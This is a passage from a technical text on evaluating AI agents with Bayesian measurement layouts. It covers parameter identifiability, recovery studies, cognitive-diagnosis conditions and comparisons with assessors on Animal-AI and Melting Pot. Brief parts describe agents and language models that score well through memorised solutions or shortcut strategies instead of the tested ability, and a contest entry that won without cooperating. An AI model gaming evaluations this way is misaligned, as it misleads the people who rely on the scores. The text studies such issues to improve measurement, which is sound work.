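Agents 15 and 16 go to the place where they last saw the reward, which works on every item except some of the chick items. Agent 15 passes every item where this strategy works and fails the rest. Agent 16 passes with probability 0.95 when the strategy works and 0.25 when it does not. The modellers concluded that both agents had object permanence, and the model estimated this ability at 50, the same as for the perfect agent.

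Agent 15 failed only about 1 per cent of the items, or some 20. These failures were on chick items, which have only one other place for the reward and therefore a demand of 4, the lowest in the battery. The agent passed grid items with a demand of 44. No single value of object permanence can explain both results, and a lower estimate would have mispredicted many of the passes, so the failures could not lower the agent's object permanence estimate much.

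The failures also did not stand out. For an agent that passes 99 per cent of items, a Brier score of 0.026 corresponds to predicted success probabilities of roughly 0.86. Those probabilities imply about 300 failures in 2,188 items, so another 20 would not look unusual.

Even the few chick items in the battery could have exposed the strategy. If the reward moves after the agent loses sight of it, an agent with object permanence might fail the item with probability 0.05, while Agent 16 fails it with probability 0.75. Each failure is 15 times as likely under imitation, so three failures in a row favour imitation by 3,375 to 1. The model never made this comparison because it could not represent the strategy.

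Once the builder has recorded whether the reward moved out of sight, the model can treat this feature the same way it treats lava, with a capability equal to the agent's success rate on items that have it. If 18 of the chick items had the feature and Agent 15 failed them all, the estimate under a flat prior would be 0.05. The profile would then show that the agent can find a hidden reward where it disappeared but cannot work out where it went afterwards.

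Language models can present the same problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with items from a popular tutorial site. The highest-scoring models are those trained on the site, and their scores barely change on a repeat test. The scores reflect memorised solutions, which newly written problems would reveal but more items from the same site would not.

In Animal-AI, a tunnel would be a second way to separate where the reward disappears from where it ends up. An agent might watch a reward roll into an opaque tunnel that leads behind one of three walls. The following items would help distinguish an imitator from an agent that has object permanence but struggles with something else.

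| Item | Agent with object permanence | Agent that goes to where it last saw the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque tunnel leading behind a wall | goes behind the wall | goes to the tunnel entrance |
| Transparent tunnel leading behind the same wall | goes behind the wall | goes behind the wall |
| Reward goes behind a wall, then the lights go out briefly | goes behind the wall | goes behind the wall |
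| Reward rolls past an empty tunnel and behind another wall | goes behind the other wall | goes behind the other wall |

The first two items differ only in where the agent last sees the reward, so an agent that passes the second and fails the first probably relies on that place. The third shows whether darkness alone confuses the agent. The fourth would detect a different imitator, one that has learned to go to the far end of any tunnel. Each kind of item should appear with and without ramps and platforms, so that the model cannot attribute failures caused by the strategy to one of those obstacles.

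## Which capabilities the data can and cannot identify

A posterior can stay wide because the agent attempted too few items, or because several profiles predict the same results on every item in the battery. More items of the same kind will narrow it only in the first case. A parameter is *identifiable* if different values of it would predict different data. The left-right bias in the Animal-AI Olympics model is identifiable, even though its posterior was often nearly as wide as its prior. The battery has rewards on both sides, so enough further items would reveal any preference for one side.

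When a parameter is not identifiable, the builder needs to know whether the battery or the formulas are the cause. If the battery is the cause, new items can fix the problem. For example, a cup item with a platform would have fixed it for the simulated agent whose failures the model attributed to platforms. If the formulas are the cause, no item can help, and the builder has to change the model or choose a value by convention.

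### Two skills that always occur together

Suppose every item requires both navigation and vision, the demand for each skill is the same across items, and the model multiplies the chances of success on the two skills to get the chance of passing. An agent passes 36 per cent of the items. Chances of 0.9 for navigation and 0.4 for vision would produce this result, but so would 0.6 and 0.6, or 0.4 and 0.9. More items of the same kind would make the estimated pass rate more precise, but they would not help determine the chance of success for each skill.

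The estimates can still look reasonable. With flat priors from 0 to 1, each chance starts with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.29. After an unlimited number of these items, the mean would be 0.63 and the standard deviation 0.18. The estimates improve because neither chance can be below 0.36 if their product is 0.36, but more of these items can't reduce the standard deviation below 0.18. The posterior draws show the problem more clearly than the means and standard deviations do, because the two chances have a correlation of −0.97.

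Varying the demands helps only slightly if they rise and fall together. If both demands in the items above were 3, chances of 0.9 and 0.4 would correspond to capabilities of 5.2 and 2.6, and two chances of 0.6 would correspond to two capabilities of 3.4.

| Item | Navigation 5.2, vision 2.6 | Navigation 3.4, vision 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both demands at 1 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Both demands at 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
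| Both demands at 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Navigation alone, demand 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Separating these profiles by two standard errors would take roughly 500 items with both demands at 5, but only about seven items that need navigation alone. Even the 500 items would not show which skill is stronger, because when the two demands are equal on every item, an agent with navigation 2.6 and vision 5.2 has the same predicted results as one with the values swapped. The posterior then has two separate peaks. Wu, Martinková and Erosheva (2026), in *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models*, call parameters "locally identifiable" when only finitely many sets of values fit the data, as here.

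### Capabilities and the intercept

In the model that Prunty and colleagues used for language tasks, raising every capability and lowering the intercept by the same amount leaves predicted success unchanged on every item that needs at least one of the capabilities. Suppose an item demands 3 of each of two capabilities. An agent with capabilities of 4 and 2 and an intercept of 0 has margins of 1 and −1, which average 0, so its predicted success is 0.5. An agent with capabilities of 5 and 3 and an intercept of −1 has margins of 2 and 0, which average 1. Adding the intercept gives 0, so the prediction is again 0.5. The two agents also match under the soft minimum, which rises by exactly 1 when every margin does.

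A builder can search for such combinations before testing any agent by calculating how much each item's total, the number that goes into the logistic function, changes when each parameter rises by 1. With averaging, the result is as follows.

| Item | Skill A up by 1 | Skill B up by 1 | Intercept up by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Needs A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs B only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
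| Needs neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Raising both capabilities by 1 and lowering the intercept by 1 changes the first three totals by 0.5 + 0.5 − 1, 1 − 1 and 1 − 1, which are all zero, and changes the last total by −1. So items that need only one skill can't separate the capabilities from the intercept, and only an item with no demands can measure the intercept. In Animal-AI, such an item might start the agent in contact with the reward.

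For larger models, software can calculate the *rank* of this table, which is the number of columns that are not combinations of the others. If the rank equals the number of parameters, any small change in the parameters alters at least one prediction. Wu and colleagues applied this test to a five-item model with 21 free parameters and found a rank of 21. In most measurement layouts, the entries depend on the agent's capabilities, so the builder should repeat the calculation for several plausible capability profiles.

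When the data include no items without demands, the prior has to set the baseline. *Beyond the high score* fits a separate layout to each entry in Melting Pot, a contest that tests how agents cooperate. Its model has a parameter for success when a scenario imposes no cooperation demands, and the prior on this parameter is skewed towards high values because entries usually do well then. That prior is sensible if experience supports it, but the seven capability estimates may depend partly on it.

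For a single agent, setting the intercept to zero is simpler. The predictions stay the same as long as the priors are wide enough to let the capabilities shift, and each capability is again the demand at which the agent succeeds half the time.

### Slopes, weights and noise

A change in the slope can offset a change in the scale of measurement. A capability of 4, a demand of 2 and a slope of 1 give 1 × (4 − 2) = 2. Halving the capability and demand and doubling the slope gives the same result, 2 × (2 − 1) = 2. The slope can therefore be interpreted only after the builder has chosen the units of the demand.

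Even then, the demand has to vary across items. Prunty and colleagues apply the slope to the demand alone, so the margin is capability − slope × demand. If every item has a demand of 2, a capability of 4 with a slope of 1 gives the same margin, 2, as a capability of 6 with a slope of 2. Items with a demand of 1 would separate the two, but the predicted success rates are 0.95 and 0.98, so telling them apart would take about 140 such items that need no other skill. The language demand varies little in their battery, since every question needs language and 97 per cent need it at level 1 or 2.

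A weight lets one capability count for more than another by multiplying its margin. If the weight and the slope on demand are both free, no battery can determine them. For example, a weight of 1, a capability of 4 and a slope of 1 give a weighted margin of 4 − demand, and so do a weight of 2, a capability of 2 and a slope of 0.5. The builder must therefore fix either the weight or the slope. If the slope is fixed at 1, tasks with varied demands can identify the weight. A weight of 2 with a capability of 3 and a weight of 1 with a capability of 4 give the same weighted margin at a demand of 2, but at a demand of 4 the weighted margins are −2 and 0.

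Noise and low ability can produce the same pass rate. Suppose an agent passes 70 per cent of items with a demand of 3, and in the model, noise produces a pass half the time when it interferes. The agent may have no noise and a 0.70 chance of success, or it may have a noise level of 0.5 and succeed with probability 0.9 when noise does not interfere, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 is also 0.70. Easy items can distinguish these explanations, because at a demand of 0 the agent without noise would pass 98 per cent of the time and the noisy one 75 per cent.

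### Agents that pass or fail everything

If an agent passes all 20 items with a demand of 4, there is no best estimate of its capability, because higher values always fit the results better. A capability of 6 would produce 20 passes 8 per cent of the time, and a capability of 8 would do so 70 per cent of the time. The results therefore support only a lower bound. Capabilities below about 5.8 would produce 20 passes less than 5 per cent of the time, so 5.8 is a reasonable bound at the 95 per cent level.

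Adding easy items is an inefficient way to raise the lower bound. After 200 consecutive passes at the same demand, the bound would be 8.2, and it would depend on the logistic curve being accurate far from the demands in the battery. Twenty passes at a demand of 8 would give a bound of 9.8, and if the agent failed some of those items, the builder could estimate the capability instead of only bounding it.

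By the same reasoning, if an agent fails all 20 items at a demand of 4, its capability has an upper bound of about 2.2. If the items require two capabilities, the failures don't set an upper bound on either one, because a very low value for one would explain every failure, whatever the value of the other.

### A recovery study with correlated demands

These problems can occur together in a real test battery, and a recovery study shows how much they matter. Prunty and colleagues drew 20 agents at random from their model's prior, simulated each agent's answers to about 19,500 benchmark questions, and fitted the model to those answers.

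The battery was difficult to analyse because hard questions tend to need many abilities at once. To reduce the overlap, Prunty and colleagues merged 16 capabilities into eight groups, combining those whose demands rose and fell together. For example, planning, procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial navigation became one capability. Merging makes the estimates more stable, but a low estimate for this combined capability doesn't show which of the four is weak.

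Considerable overlap remained between the capabilities that the questions need. Every question needs language, so no question tests any of the other seven capabilities alone. Almost every question also needs information integration and control, which covers working memory and similar skills.

This is particularly harmful when the model averages the margins and the slope is fixed. The average margin is the average capability minus the average demand, and the builder already knows the demands. A result is therefore evidence only about the average of the capabilities the item needs, however the demand levels vary. Two capabilities that every item needs always appear as a sum. The next table compares capabilities of 5 and 3 with capabilities of 4 and 4. As before, τ is the temperature of the soft minimum.

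| Demands | 5 and 3, averaging | 4 and 4, averaging | 5 and 3, τ = 1 | 4 and 4, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

Averaging gives both agents the same predictions, but the soft minimum gives them different ones because a high demand lowers predicted performance more when it falls on a weak skill than on a strong one.

To measure recovery, Prunty and colleagues correlated each capability's true values with its estimates across the 20 agents. They adjusted the simulation to keep the agents' average pass rate on the questions at 60 per cent.

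| Capability | Questions that need it | Averaging | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control | 100% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Language | 100% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Semantic memory | 99% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
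| Social cognition | 42% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Mean | | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.61 is about what one would expect if the model could not separate the most common capabilities at all. If results revealed only the sum of two independent capabilities with the same spread, the best estimate of each would correlate with its true value at 0.71, or at 0.58 if the sum were of three. The three capabilities that nearly every question needs have recoveries of 0.61, 0.67 and 0.73 under averaging.

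Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 because its lowest recovery correlation, 0.76 for instrumental reasoning, was higher than the lowest at any other setting. At τ = 2 the mean correlation was slightly higher, but the lowest fell to 0.72. With 20 agents, a correlation of 0.76 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.90, so these results are weak evidence for preferring either setting. The improvement over averaging is more convincing, because we can see from the formulas why averaging should fail. At τ = 1 the estimates were off by 0.34 of a rating level on average, compared with about 0.64 for guessing the prior mean every time.

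### Separate and shared intercepts

In the same study, Prunty and colleagues compared three choices of intercept: a separate one for each agent, one shared by all agents, and one set to the true value from the simulation. They tested how each choice affects estimates of an agent's *level*, its average across the eight capabilities, and the *shape* of its profile, meaning how far each capability lies above or below that average. For example, capabilities of 4 and 2 have the same shape as capabilities of 5 and 3 but a lower level.

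| Measure | Separate | Shared | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of shape | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Recovery of level | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average size of the correlations between capabilities in an agent's posterior | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Pairs of agents in the right order of suitability for a task | 53% | 90% | 89% |

With separate intercepts, the model recovered each agent's relative strengths but almost nothing about its overall ability. It was therefore hardly better than chance at choosing the better of two agents for a task. The comparison of pooling rules probably used separate intercepts too, since its weakest estimate at τ = 1 had narrowed by the same amount as in the separate-intercept fits. If so, its recoveries would have been somewhat higher with a shared intercept.

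The shared intercept solves the practical problem but weakens the claim to measure each agent alone, because it brings back the dependence on other systems that Burden and colleagues criticised in item response theory. Prunty and colleagues warn that adding or removing agents may move the common reference point, so levels from separately fitted groups should not be compared.

The data do not determine the shared intercept either. If every capability of every agent rose by 1 and the shared intercept fell by 1, all the predictions would stay the same. A recovery of 0.98 does not rule out such a shift, because it is a correlation, and adding the same amount to every estimate leaves a correlation unchanged. Setting every agent's intercept to zero would make the agents just as comparable, and the estimates would not depend on which other agents were in the group.

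Either choice assumes that agents do not differ in how often they fail for reasons unrelated to the demands. Suppose two agents have identical capabilities, but one often gives its answers in a format that the scoring program rejects. If the rejected answers have the same effect as an intercept of −1 instead of 0, that agent's estimates will be one level lower on all eight capabilities. A few demand-free questions, such as asking the agent to copy a word in the required format, would show that the format is the cause.

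### Why the study cannot validate the model

The same formulas that generated the answers were then fitted to them, so every assumption was guaranteed to be correct, including the pooling rule, the slope of 1 and the common intercept. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of how capabilities combine in real tasks to future work.

The choice of τ is the most questionable result of this circularity. Recovery is better at τ = 1 because capabilities are easier to separate in a simulated world where weak skills hold agents back. This is not evidence that real language models work this way. If a model's strengths compensate for its weaknesses, a fit with τ = 1 will still produce separate estimates for language and working memory, but the separation will come from the formula. A more demanding study would simulate agents with one value of τ and fit them with another.

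The simulated agents also covered a narrower range than real ones. Their capabilities ran from 1.08 to 4.60, while 18 of the 48 estimates for six real systems fall outside this range. One estimate for semantic memory is 6.34, although no question demands more than level 4. Estimates that high are closer to lower bounds than to measurements, and the study did not test how well the model recovers such high capabilities.

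Good recovery also doesn't show that the model includes the right capabilities. Truong and Koyejo point out in *AI Measurement Science* that substantively different structures can imply the same responses, so researchers need several kinds of evidence to support a measurement. One analyst might explain a set of results by planning and memory, and another by familiarity with the format and length of the text. Both models could be fully identifiable and recover their own simulated agents very well.

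### How priors hide the problem

Bayesian software gives a finite estimate for every parameter with a proper prior, even when the data contain no information about it. One example is the level of an agent with its own intercept, where the level is the average of the agent's capabilities. Under the priors that Prunty and colleagues chose, each capability has a standard deviation of 0.8 around a mean of 3.0, so the average of eight capabilities has a standard deviation of 0.8/√8, or 0.28, around the same mean. The intercept's prior is much wider, so the intercept absorbs nearly all the differences between agents. If the data determined everything except the level, the estimated level would be about 3.0 ± 0.28 for weak and strong agents alike.

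*Contraction*, a common diagnostic, does not reveal this problem. It is 1 minus the ratio of posterior to prior variance, so it is 0 if the data add nothing and close to 1 if they determine the parameter. In the case just described, each capability would have a standard deviation of 0.28 instead of 0.8, for a contraction of 0.88. All eight capabilities would appear to be well measured, although nobody could tell whether the whole profile should be a level higher. In the recovery study, replacing separate intercepts with a shared one raised the smallest contraction only from 0.71 to 0.81, while the recovery of level rose from 0.12 to 0.98.

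Two other checks work better. The builder can change the prior and refit the model. With separate intercepts, changing the prior mean from 3 to 4 would raise every agent's level by about 1 and leave the predictions almost unchanged. The builder can also simulate more items. Doubling the number of items normally reduces the standard deviation of an identifiable parameter by about 30 per cent, while the standard deviation of an unidentifiable parameter stops falling.

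### Conditions from cognitive diagnosis models

Educational researchers have proved exact identifiability conditions for a related family, cognitive diagnosis models, which describe each test-taker by which skills they have or lack. A table called the *Q-matrix* has a row for each item and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the item needs the skill. In the DINA model, a basic model of this kind, someone who has all the skills an item needs passes unless they slip, and someone who lacks at least one passes only by guessing.

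Gu and Xu (2017) proved in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* that a DINA model's parameters are identifiable exactly when the Q-matrix meets three conditions. *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (2019) names these conditions.

- Completeness: for each skill, at least one item needs that skill and no other.
- Repeated measurement: at least three items need each skill.
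- Distinctiveness: after one single-skill item per skill is set aside, no two columns of the remaining table are the same.

Without a single-skill item for each skill, a test can fail to show which skills a pupil has. If one item needs addition and all the others need both addition and multiplication, a pupil who cannot add is expected to fail them all, apart from lucky guesses, whether or not the pupil can multiply. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) groups profiles that a test cannot tell apart, and it would put a pupil who can only multiply in the same group as one who can do neither. The test can still show whether a pupil who can add can also multiply, so what it can identify depends on who takes it.

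Gu and Xu showed why distinctiveness is needed by simulating a test with one item for skill A, one for skill B and eight that need both. The test meets the other two conditions, but the columns for A and B are identical across the last eight items. With 100,000 simulated test-takers, two solutions fitted the data equally well, to every decimal place shown. The first put the chance of guessing correctly at 0.20 on each single-skill item, while the second put it at 0.32 on one and 0.05 on the other. The eight combined items show only who has both skills, which leaves four equations for five unknown quantities. Adding one more item for skill A alone would make the columns different and solve the problem.

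These conditions guarantee that the slip rates, the guessing rates and the share of people with each combination of skills can be estimated accurately as the number of test-takers grows. A measurement layout, however, usually has one test-taker and takes its item properties from the recorded features. Gu and Xu discuss a closer parallel, in which the slip and guessing rates are known and each person's profile is a parameter. Completeness is then enough to make the profiles identifiable, but a fixed set of items cannot determine them reliably, however many people take the test. Each person has to attempt a growing number of items, including a growing number of single-skill ones.

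Researchers can learn the Q-matrix itself from the responses of a population. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) proves that 12 suitably designed items can be enough for eight skills under the DINA model, whereas earlier results required 17. One agent's results would not be enough to learn the matrix, so whoever builds a measurement layout has to specify the task demands.

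Skills in a layout come in degrees. Wu and colleagues proved the first identifiability result for diagnosis models in which mastery can take any value from 0 to 1. They showed that, for two or more skills, three single-skill items per skill are enough for local identifiability. They did not show that three are necessary, and results from the simulated language agents suggest that a layout needs none if its pooling rule is correct. Single-skill items are still useful because they make the estimates depend much less on that rule.

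An item whose demands on the other skills are very easy to meet can replace a single-skill item. If an agent's navigation ability exceeds the item's demand by 5, navigation succeeds 99 per cent of the time, so under a product rule nearly every failure must come from something else. This substitution also works for the soft minimum at τ = 1, but not for averaging, where a large margin on the easy skill hides a weakness in the other.

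A single-skill item can be unnecessary when the skill has a prerequisite. If nobody can multiply without being able to add, no pupil has multiplication alone, so the test doesn't have to detect that profile. Gu and Xu expected weaker conditions to be enough in such cases. But the builder has to be right about the prerequisite, and prerequisites are harder to know for an AI system than for a pupil who learned the skills in a set order.

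### A checklist for builders

1. Calculate how each parameter affects the prediction for each item, for several plausible profiles, and check that the rank equals the number of parameters. This needs no results from any agent.
2. For each capability, include items that need it alone or that make every other demand very easy. Spread them over several levels.
3. Vary demands independently. If two demands always occur together and new items are impossible, merge the capabilities and give the result a name that covers both.
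4. Add items with practically no demands, to measure the intercept and the noise level. If there are none, set the intercept to zero and state this beside the profile.
5. Choose the units of each demand, and fix either the slope or the weight.
6. Test agents on items that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail. If an agent passes or fails everything, report a bound.
7. Print the correlations between parameters with the estimates, and look for separate peaks in the posterior.
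8. Fit the model again with a different prior mean. Any estimate that follows the prior is mostly an assumption.
9. Run a recovery study on the actual battery, with capabilities that extend beyond the range expected in real agents. Then repeat it with agents that follow a different pooling rule from the one in the model.

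## Checking predictions against simpler predictors

A recovery study cannot show whether real agents follow a layout's formulas, so builders also test the layout's predictions on held-out items. A Brier score from such a test means little without another predictor's score to compare it with. Burden and colleagues compared the 2023 layouts only with each agent's average success rate, for both the Animal-AI competitors and the simulated agents. Beating the average shows that the task features carry some information about success, but not that the layout uses it better than an ordinary statistical model would.

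### Which predictors to compare

After the agent's average, the next simplest predictor is a regression on the same features, which gives each feature a weight. If the regression predicts as well as the layout, the layout's capabilities and linking functions do not improve accuracy, though they may still make the results easier to interpret.

A more demanding comparison is with an *assessor*, a model that estimates the probability of each possible score for a given system on a given problem. It learns from the system's results on test data, which the system did not train on. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), who defined assessors this way in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own.

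Many machine-learning methods can serve as assessors. XGBoost, for example, builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables that makes predictions for a new table without further training. Language models can also act as assessors. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes an experiment in which a small model could reject almost half of a much larger model's failures before the larger model was run. Another candidate is the tested model's own confidence, although *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) cites work in which assessors outperformed it on over 100 language tasks.

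A perfect assessor would make only the errors caused by randomness in the agent's behaviour, so a good assessor gives a rough idea of how much the features can predict. Comparing it with the other predictors helps locate a layout's faults.

| Result on held-out items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No model beats the average | the features miss what matters to this agent, or there are too few items |
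| The regression beats the layout | a linking function has the wrong shape |
| The assessor clearly beats both | features combine in a way that neither formula allows |
| All three models do equally well | the predictions give no reason to prefer the layout's structure |

### Does a capability depend on the mix of items?

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues defend layouts for a different reason. They argue that a capability is a property of the agent and should stay the same when the test items change, whereas the coefficients of a logistic regression depend on which tasks the agent attempted. They also object that a flexible assessor may learn that an agent succeeds at low and high demands but fails in between, which is not how capabilities usually work. The second problem is easy to fix, because XGBoost has a setting that stops predicted success from rising as a demand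 rises.

The argument about coefficients is weaker than it looks, because the simplest layout is equivalent to a logistic regression on the same demand. The layout predicts success with σ(a × (capability − demand)). The regression has an intercept of a × capability and a coefficient of −a, so dividing the intercept by a gives the capability. A change in the items that alters the regression's coefficients can therefore alter the estimated capability too.

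*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) explains when such changes happen. If someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the best slope depends on which part of the curve the data cover. If the relationship is straight, the best line is the same everywhere. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends this to regression in general, and in effect defines a correctly specified model as one whose estimates do not depend on the distribution of the inputs. A model's estimates are therefore stable because its formula is right, whatever the builder calls its parameters.

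Suppose an agent has a capability of 5 but also guesses correctly on a third of the tasks it would otherwise fail. If the layout's builder overlooks guessing and fits the usual σ(capability − demand), the inferred capability will depend on how hard the test is, even with unlimited data.

| Demand of every item | True pass rate | Inferred capability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 5.7 |
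| 9 | 0.35 | 8.4 |

A formula that includes guessing would give 5 in every row, and so would a logistic regression with the same allowance for guessing.

An inferred capability is stable only if the linking function has the right shape across all the demands in both tests. The model must also include the features that affect success, or any it omits must relate to the demands in the same way in both tests. The tests must also provide enough results to outweigh the prior. A builder can check for stability by fitting the layout separately to the easier and harder halves of the battery. If the two capability estimates differ by much more than their uncertainty, the formula or the features are wrong.

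### The Melting Pot contest

Tešić and colleagues compared layouts with assessors on results from Melting Pot, a suite of simulated worlds for groups of agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes its guiding principle as always measuring how well agents generalise, in this case to unfamiliar social situations. Each scenario combines a *substrate* (the physical world and its rules) with a background population of other players. In the Clean Up substrate, for example, players divide their time between cleaning a river and eating apples. The agents under test may know the substrate but have never met the background players.

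*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition with four substrates and 51 scenarios that the contestants had not seen. An entry's score was the average reward of its own agents. Tešić and colleagues analysed 26 submissions. Of these, 18 had played each scenario 80 times, and the other 8, which were weaker, had played each one 20 times. They averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 16 or 4 results per scenario, and rescaled them to a range of 0 to 1.

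Trivedi and colleagues had tagged each scenario with 16 yes-or-no demands. Tešić and colleagues dropped partner choice and ostracism, which occurred in exactly the same scenarios as time pressure, and sanctioning, which occurred in exactly the same scenarios as teaching. Of the remaining 13, they kept the seven that correlated with lower scores: prosocial behaviour towards newcomers, visiting (being outnumbered by background players), time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

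Tešić and colleagues reasoned that a demand should make a scenario harder, so a tag that correlates with higher scores is not behaving like a demand. But a tag can also correlate with higher scores because it is common in a substrate where scores are high, and dropping the tag leaves that problem unexamined. Some tags occur in so few scenarios that those few can determine whether the correlation is positive or negative. They suggest that reversing the positively correlated tags might reveal further capabilities, but they considered the data too sparse to try it. They also appear to have selected the demands using all the results, including those they later set aside for testing, which gives every model that uses the seven demands a slight advantage over the average.

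They left the substrates out of the model too, again for lack of data. This matters because the XGBoost assessor in Trivedi and colleagues' earlier analysis relied most on two substrates and the visitor tag. A demand that occurs mainly in one substrate can act as a proxy for it, as platforms did for task type with one of the simulated Animal-AI agents. For example, one contestant's agents did badly in Allelopathic Harvest, where players plant and eat coloured berries, because the team had mixed up red and blue. Some of its scenarios test whether agents follow the local convention about which colour to plant, so a layout without substrates could report the colour mistake as a weakness in following conventions.

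### What the base chance means

The Melting Pot layout gives each submission a *base chance* and seven abilities between 0 and 1. Each demand contributes one factor, which is the matching ability if the demand is present and the base chance if it is absent. The predicted score is the product of the seven factors, and observed scores vary around it. Tešić and colleagues ran four chains for each submission, and the R-hat values were at most 1.001.

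The paper describes the base chance as the probability of success when a scenario has none of the demands. But for such a scenario, the formula raises the base chance to the seventh power, so a base chance of 0.9 predicts a score of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Similarly, the prior on the base chance has a mean of 0.83 but implies a mean score of only 0.42 in scenarios without demands.

The base chance also depends on how many demands the builder lists. The highest estimate in the appendix, 0.853 for one of Team 2's entries, predicts a score of 0.33 on a task with no demands. With all 16 tags kept in the model, the same prediction would require a base chance of 0.93.

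The abilities are difficult to compare between submissions for the same reason. The following predictions use the average estimates in the appendix.

| Submission | Base chance | Score with no demands | Reciprocity ability | Score if only reciprocity is demanded | Visitor ability | Score if only visiting is demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 2, entry 6 | 0.853 | 0.33 | 0.538 | 0.21 | 0.724 | 0.28 |
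| Team 1, entry 3 | 0.837 | 0.29 | 0.416 | 0.14 | 0.974 | 0.33 |
| Team 4, entry 15 | 0.811 | 0.23 | 0.820 | 0.23 | 0.508 | 0.14 |
| Team 8, entry 18 | 0.791 | 0.19 | 0.664 | 0.16 | 0.681 | 0.17 |
| Team 9, entry 22 | 0.780 | 0.18 | 0.475 | 0.11 | 0.752 | 0.17 |
| Team 11, entry 26 | 0.742 | 0.12 | 0.653 | 0.11 | 0.627 | 0.10 |

Team 11's entry has a much higher reciprocity ability than Team 1's, but the model predicts a lower score for it when reciprocity is the only demand, because its low base chance enters the product six times and outweighs its higher ability. Team 1's visitor ability exceeds its base chance, so adding the visitor demand raises its predicted score from 0.29 to 0.33. Visiting therefore does not act as a demand for Team 1's entry, although it did on average across the submissions used to select the tags.

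The estimates would be easier to read if the base chance entered once, as the predicted score without demands, and each ability were the share of that score that remains when its demand is present. Team 1 would then keep 50 per cent of its score when reciprocity is demanded, and Team 11 would keep 88 per cent. The predictions would be identical if the priors were adjusted to match. An absent demand would multiply the score by 1, as an absent ramp does in the Animal-AI model.

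Written this way, the layout is very close to a linear regression on the same demands. Both have one baseline and seven effects, but the layout's effects multiply instead of adding. For Team 2's entry, convention following alone lowers the predicted score from 0.33 to 0.14, and reciprocity alone lowers it to 0.21. If a scenario demands both, the layout predicts 0.09, whereas adding the two reductions would give 0.01.

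### High scores without cooperation

Tešić and colleagues found that the higher-scoring submissions had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following. They consider it "plausible" that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation, and say that at least one top team "may have optimised" for such conditions. They also allow that the leaders may simply have been more competent in general.

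The base chances alone are weak evidence for the first explanation. Most scenarios lack most of the demands, so the base chance supplies most of the factors in the model, and an entry with high scores overall will almost inevitably have a high base chance. Also, a scenario with "no demands" lacks only the seven demands that the model kept. It may still have had one of the six tags that were dropped because they were not associated with lower scores, and those tags describe cooperation too.

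The intervals around the base chances are probably too narrow as well. For Team 2's entry, the 94 per cent credible interval runs from 0.846 to 0.859. The model treats its 653 training blocks as independent, although they come from only 51 scenarios. If blocks from the same scenario have nearly the same score, the interval should be up to about four times as wide.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence for the suspicion that a leading entry could win without cooperating with strangers, and it does not rely on the layout. Trivedi and colleagues found that when a team's own agents earned high rewards, the background players often earned little. The winning team wrote its policies by hand for each substrate. In Territory: Rooms, where players compete for land, its agents began with a fixed sequence of actions so that they could recognise one another, and later attacked background players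 within reach.

### Accuracy on familiar scenarios

Tešić and colleagues compared their layout with the average score, a linear regression, XGBoost and TabPFN. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of a model's squared error to that of the average, so a model that only matches the average gets about 0. The layout and the three other models beat the average for most submissions. The text lists entry 19 from Team 12 and entry 26 from Team 11 as exceptions, but a caption in the appendix lists only Team 11's entry 25. XGBoost and TabPFN were slightly more accurate than the layout and the linear regression.

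For several other submissions, all the models predicted poorly, and Tešić and colleagues interpreted profiles only where the layout's R² was above 0.25. This is a modest requirement, since it means a typical error at least 13 per cent smaller than that from always predicting the average. The layout and the linear regression have similar formulas, so their similar accuracy is unsurprising.

The test was also easy. The 816 blocks for each well-tested submission were split into 653 for training and 163 for testing. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, at least one scenario had blocks in both sets. If the split was random, as is usual, nearly every scenario did. On average, about 13 of a scenario's 16 blocks would be in the training set, and the chance that all 16 landed in the test set is practically zero. The comparison therefore shows how well the models predict further episodes of scenarios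 that were already in their training set.

This kind of split favours the flexible assessors. If only one scenario has a particular combination of demands, XGBoost can learn that scenario's average score and repeat it for the held-out blocks. The layout predicts all 51 scenarios from only eight numbers, so it can memorise much less. On new scenarios, the small lead of XGBoost and TabPFN might disappear, or every model might do worse than predicting the average.

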